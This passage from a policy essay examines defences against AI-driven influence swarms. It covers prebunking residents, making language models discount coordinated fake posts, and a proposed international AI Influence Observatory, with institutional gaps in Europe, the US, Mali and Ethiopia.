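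That is encouraging, because the warning protected people's estimate of what a group believed. But it named one petition and gave evidence against it that people could check. A general warning that "many accounts in this debate may be fake" would give residents no way to tell which ones. In their 2025 preprint, Schroeder and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could exploit the alertness that prebunking creates.

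The city could reduce that risk by teaching one specific lesson, such as how an operator builds up a fake local account over several months, and by including examples of genuine accounts that look odd. After a confirmed attack, it could say how many accounts the platform removed and that the residents' association was not part of the swarm. A trial could use the resident's test above and count both the fakes people catch and the real neighbours they wrongly suspect.

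### What would it mean to immunise an AI model?

The *Science* article suggests that prebunking could help "systems" as well as people to spot swarms, and calls this "model immunization". It describes no method, but the aim follows from the authors' fear that language models will learn from invented chatter. A chatbot that reads the contractor's 500 posts, for example, may tell a user who asks about the tram that most residents oppose it.

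Before training, a developer could run a coordination detector on web text and treat 500 linked accounts, for example, as one source. The closest equivalent of a vaccine would come during training, when the developer could show the model examples of swarm-made discussions, labelled as such, and reward it for saying that they are weak evidence of public opinion. When the finished chatbot searches the web, it could check whether the accounts it finds are independent before summarising their views.

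The last step is essential against fast campaigns. Chatbots were repeating the accusation in the Talarico video by the next morning, long before any company could have retrained a model on examples of it.

Immunised models, like over-warned people, could dismiss genuine posts. A developer could test for this by asking a model what residents think of the tram, first with the swarm's 500 posts in its search results and then with 500 posts from the residents' association that share a suggested text and a link. A model that dismissed both sets would resist the swarm, but a councillor who relied on its answer would also ignore 500 real people.

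## What could an international observatory do?

A swarm that uses several platforms in several countries can look small to anyone who investigates only one of them. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) presents evidence from a single company, which banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. But social media companies, not OpenAI, hold the records of who posted the operators' material and who read it.

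Schroeder and colleagues propose the AI Influence Observatory to bring such evidence together in a standard form, so that investigators in one country can check and use findings from another.

### Members, evidence and reports

The observatory's academic groups, NGOs and multilateral institutions (bodies that several governments run together) would draw on three kinds of evidence.

- **Technical signals:** Platforms would supply narrowly defined data that protects users' privacy. A record might show that 500 accounts changed topic on the same days, with a code in place of each account's name.
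- **Reports from people:** Civil-society groups, journalists and whistleblowers would contribute what they know. An insider could reveal who paid for a campaign, which posts alone seldom show.
- **Independent analysis:** Vetted researchers would work in "sandboxes". The authors don't define these, but the word usually means a secure system where researchers can analyse sensitive data and take away only the results.

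This kind of sandbox differs from a simulation such as IO Factory, where Olejnik and colleagues can look up every operator's goal and which posts each civilian saw. Investigators of a real campaign would have to reconstruct that record from incomplete evidence.

Several sources are more convincing than one only if they are independent. If an NGO learned about a swarm from a platform's announcement, its report adds nothing to the platform's data. A swarm could also send in false reports, as it could with an AI shield, so the observatory would need to know who its informants are without publishing their names.

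For severe incidents that cross borders, Schroeder and colleagues suggest a separate and impartial multilateral mechanism to evaluate the claims and publish a verified report. The observatory would have no power to punish anyone, but national and regional regulators could use the verified reports as evidence for their own enforcement or economic sanctions. Schroeder and colleagues also don't want the observatory to impose "top-down reputational penalties", but a report that names a company or government will damage its reputation anyway. The accused should therefore have a chance to answer before publication.

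The observatory would not judge whether posts are true. In the tram case, it could report that one operator ran 500 accounts, but not whether the line would bankrupt the city. It would still have to check some facts, such as whether the fake baker's bakery exists.

It is less clear who would set up the observatory. Marcus and colleagues rule out a government-run body, while the *Science* article ends with a scenario in which governments launch the observatory. Governments could fund it without running it, but neither text explains how it would stay independent of them.

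### One campaign across a border

Suppose the tram line will cross into a neighbouring country, where a second town will vote in 60 days on whether to pay its share of the cost. The contractor runs 500 accounts on a social network in the first country and 200 on a video app in the second. It also tests its slogans in groups on a messaging app. An investigation might go as follows.

1. **Day 1:** A fact-checking group notices that the fake baker's story about lost takings has appeared across the river, where a supposed florist tells it. The group sends the observatory a report.
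2. **Day 5:** The social network supplies a coded record of 500 accounts that changed theme on the same six days in the past two months.
3. **Day 15:** The video app gives vetted researchers access to a sandbox. They find 200 accounts that changed theme on the same six days. The messaging app does not reply.
4. **Day 25:** One of the contractor's employees sends the observatory an invoice. The customer is a bus company that the second country's government owns.
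5. **Day 35:** A journalist confirms that the invoice is genuine, and another research group repeats the analysis without knowing the first group's conclusion.
6. **Day 40:** Because the evidence now points to a government, the case goes to the multilateral investigators. They ask the government, the bus company and the contractor to respond.
7. **Day 90:** The investigators publish the number of accounts, their reach, the evidence and the replies. Regulators in both countries decide whether to act.

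Even in this version, where most people cooperate, the full report appears a month after the vote, so the observatory could publish in stages. By day 35, it could announce that about 700 accounts in the two countries appear to act together, and save the question of who paid until the full report. That way, the bus company would not be accused before anyone had finished checking the claim.

### Where the investigation could stall

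Without the messaging app's records, the researchers may never learn where the campaign started. Privacy protections are another obstacle, because if each platform replaces account names with its own codes, nobody can tell whether the baker on one platform is also the florist on another. In SINTEF's *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms* (2026), Schroeder says the major platforms have closed the channels researchers used to collect data. That overstates the problem in the EU, where researchers have legal routes to data, but those routes are slow, and the observatory would also need data from other countries.

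The observatory's members would have no shared standard of proof. Two groups of accounts in the tram debate changed theme on the same six days out of 60. If each group had chosen its days at random, the chance of all six matching would be about 1 in 50 million. But people who follow the debate respond to the news. If only ten of those days brought tram news, and each group responded to six of the ten at random, the chance would be about 1 in 210. Researchers who compared 1,000 unrelated pairs of groups would then expect about five perfect matches. Members could reasonably disagree about whether the match is near-proof of coordination or only a lead.

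Members would have to agree on the method before seeing the case. They should also rate their confidence separately on whether the accounts act together, whether their owners are deceiving people, and who is behind them. The matching days are evidence only of coordination, and the invoice is mainly evidence of who paid.

Requiring every member to approve a report could slow an observatory down. Suppose eight members must approve a report, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its review within two weeks. The chance that all eight finish in time is only 43 per cent. If six approvals were enough, it would be 96 per cent. Letting members publish a dissent would therefore be much faster than requiring unanimity, and readers could see where the evidence was weak.

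An accused government could refuse to answer, call the report foreign interference, or punish people who helped with it. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and access to Facebook was then blocked, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues recount. An NGO inside the country would be easier to punish than Facebook, so its role in a case may have to stay secret.

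The accused government could also be a democracy. In December 2020, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research company Graphika described French and Russian influence operations that competed for audiences in Africa. An observatory that depended on European money would need to be able to publish a report like that.

### Would a UN body do better?

The UN-backed observatory proposed in the 2025 preprint would have had member states' delegates on its board. It would have certified incidents publicly and kept an open, searchable database where election authorities could compare how well different countries' responses had worked.

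The main advantage of the network that replaced it is that no single government can block a report. In the tram case, a delegate from the second country or one of its allies could delay a UN report, but a university in a third country could publish its findings. A network can also start without a treaty and continue if it loses a member.

A UN body could probably get governments to cooperate more easily than a network of institutes could, and a country outside Europe and North America might trust it more than a group of Western universities. A network has no authority to demand data from a messaging app. Its members may compete for the same grants or publish conflicting reports on the same campaign. Someone also has to decide who may join, because an influence operator could set up an institute and apply.

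The network seems better than the UN body for exposing operations that governments run. But the most serious cases would go to its separate investigatory mechanism, which is also multilateral and so would have much of the UN body's problem. The original members should therefore keep the right to publish their own evidence if that mechanism stalls.

### What exists instead

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have founded the AI Influence Observatory. The Brussels-based NGO EU DisinfoLab still described it as a "flagship proposal" in June, when it hosted a webinar with Schroeder. The ideas under discussion included a shared classification of operations, a collection of cases, simulations, detection signals and prototype AI shields. *Algorithms under scrunity*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes AI observatories more generally as independent institutions that monitor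 AI systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan, and their effects on society.

Several institutions already do parts of the proposed job.

| Institution | What it can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU diplomatic service | Documents foreign manipulation, publishes threat reports and, since 2019, exchanges alerts with member states | Covers only foreign operations |
| European Centre for Democratic Resilience, announced in November 2025 as part of the EU's European Democracy Shield | Connects EU and national experts and their warnings | Relies on governments that take part voluntarily |
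| European Digital Media Observatory | Links fact-checkers and researchers through hubs across the EU | Depends on EU funding and has no power to demand data |
| G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, founded in 2018 | Lets governments share information and coordinate responses | Belongs to a few rich states, which keep much of the evidence secret |
| International Panel on the Information Environment, launched in 2023 | Reviews research from around the world | Does not investigate individual incidents |
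| University observatories | Investigate campaigns and publish independently | Can lose their funding or access to data |

The European Digital Media Observatory most resembles the proposed network, although it concentrates more on false content than on coordination. The EU diplomatic service comes closer to the approach in the *Science* paper. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues explain that its concept of foreign information manipulation concerns intentional, coordinated patterns of behaviour, not just whether a post is true. The service has also used DISARM, an open catalogue of manipulation techniques, to describe incidents in a common format. But a campaign run by a contractor for a local customer would fall outside its remit.

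The G7 mechanism has dealt with a case similar to the councillor's 500 angry posts. In October 2023, its Canadian team publicly reported that a network linked to China had left thousands of comments on the social media accounts of Canadian members of parliament. But outsiders could not check all the evidence behind the finding.

The International Panel on the Information Environment models itself on the UN's climate panel. It could help write the shared standard of proof, since its members already assess the quality of evidence. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026) is a policy study that also covers influence and manipulation. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from a centre in Helsinki that serves EU and NATO countries, examines Russia's AI capabilities and how Russia-linked actors use AI tools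 against other countries. Such studies help investigators recognise patterns, but voters also need someone to tell them when a campaign is targeting them.

University observatories can investigate online manipulation, but they are fragile. Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, which Menczer directs, built Botometer and helped expose the fox8 botnet. The Stanford Internet Observatory investigated influence operations from 2019, but Stanford cut it back sharply in 2024 after lawsuits, a congressional investigation and funding problems.

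### What the United States closed

The US government used to have several units that tracked foreign influence operations. It closed or reduced most of them in less than a year.

| Date | Unit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2024 | The State Department's Global Engagement Center | It closed after Congress did not renew its authority |
| 5 February 2025 | The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it |
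| February 2025 | Election security teams at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | CISA paused their work and put staff who had dealt with disinformation on leave |
| 16 April 2025 | The office that replaced the Global Engagement Center | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it |
| 20 August 2025 | The Foreign Malign Influence Center | Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced plans to dismantle it and move its core functions elsewhere |

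Rubio accused the State Department's office of helping to censor Americans. The same charge had already brought down the Disinformation Governance Board, a US government body with a much milder task. In *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*, addressed to a UK parliamentary committee, Jankowicz, whom the Biden administration appointed to lead the board in 2022, says it was meant to coordinate policy within the Department of Homeland Security and protect civil liberties. Critics were calling it a "Ministry of Truth" within hours of its launch, and the department dissolved it four months later.

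Marcus and colleagues use the same phrase for what their observatory must not become. Jankowicz is defending her record, but what happened to the board suggests that a narrow mandate will not prevent the accusation. Publishing the evidence and the rules for choosing cases might help more, because critics could check whether the observatory had investigated campaigns on both sides.

US agencies can still investigate foreign operations, but the closures also leave allies with fewer US offices to work with. These allies include the Netherlands and Canada, which worked with the FBI on its 2024 report about Russia's fake X accounts. In January 2026, President Trump also ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including Hybrid CoE. An observatory that relied on governments would now have a large gap in its evidence, which is another argument for a network that universities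 and NGOs can keep running.

### Two international calls in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

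The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" and commit to sharing information and early warnings. But they only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting on serious "cyber and AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and they set no deadline. The declaration does not mention influence operations, disinformation or elections. The phrase about other early signs could cover a swarm that threatened an election, but nobody would have to read it that way.

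Two other promises could help an observatory. Governments committed to giving whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The signatories also agreed to create a public repository of non-sensitive results from model evaluations, which could include the persuasion tests proposed in the *Science* policy forum. But the companies that signed mostly make AI models. Apart from Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, none runs a major social network, so the others could report what operators asked a model to write but not how a swarm of 500 accounts behaved.

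Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera). His call concerns AI risks in general and creates no system for reporting influence operations, but governments could include such operations in the framework. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to develop it.

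### When the government runs the operation

Most of the institutions described above belong to rich democracies, where investigators can usually count on independent courts, a free press and platforms that understand the main language. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues examine Mali and Ethiopia, where an observatory would have much less of this support. They chose Mali because severe harm was likely there, not because it is typical of African countries.

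AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English. This makes it harder for an operator to pose convincingly as a Malian shopkeeper, but it also weakens the software that moderators and investigators use. A detector may miss coded insults or flag ordinary local expressions as suspicious. The operator can get around the problem by hiring local people or writing in French, but investigators still need a working detector. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues want researchers to test detectors separately for each language, dialect and style of communication, with help from people who know the local context.

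The observatory's other sources may be weak too. In one Malian survey, about 68 per cent of journalists and media professionals worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security and justice. Studies in both countries found that pressure and a lack of reliable sources can lead fact-checkers to avoid sensitive political claims. Platforms have rarely prioritised moderation in African countries, and regulators often have little capacity to follow up a report.

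These gaps could make a database of verified incidents misleading. Suppose one country has 40 influence operations in a year and investigators verify half of them, while another has 100 and investigators verify 5 per cent. The database would show 20 incidents in the first country and five in the second, although the second had more than twice as many. The observatory would need to publish how thoroughly it had searched each country along with its findings.

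In Ethiopia, the state itself organises online influence. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research on a government "media army", paid activists and influencers, and supporters abroad who spread coordinated messages. Former officials and pro-government accounts have also shared AI-generated images and videos about Ethiopia's ambition for Red Sea access. Many of the people involved are real and believe in the cause, so a report that called them all fake would be wrong.

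The Ethiopian government has also adopted the language of fact-checking for its own messages. If the observatory accepted a state-run "fact-checking centre" as a member, the government could use the centre to report genuine critics as a swarm. A verified report would help justify repression. This risk is greater where people need anonymity to criticise the government, because they can't easily come forward to prove they exist.

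Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues propose regional "early warning and verification networks". These would build on the African Union and two regional blocs, ECOWAS in West Africa and IGAD in East Africa, which already coordinate election observation, peace mediation and cybersecurity policy. The networks would bring local knowledge that a European observatory lacks. But Mali left ECOWAS in January 2025, so they would have little influence over its government. They might also hesitate to accuse Ethiopia's government, because Ethiopia belongs to IGAD and hosts the African Union's headquarters.

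Independent researchers and journalists, including some abroad, would need a way to send evidence without going through either government. The findings would also have to reach people who are not online. Radio is still the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that the polling network Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025. When a false claim spreads from social media to a radio talk show, listeners can't see a warning label on the original post. A local station that received the observatory's report could broadcast the correction in the same language as the claim its listeners had heard.
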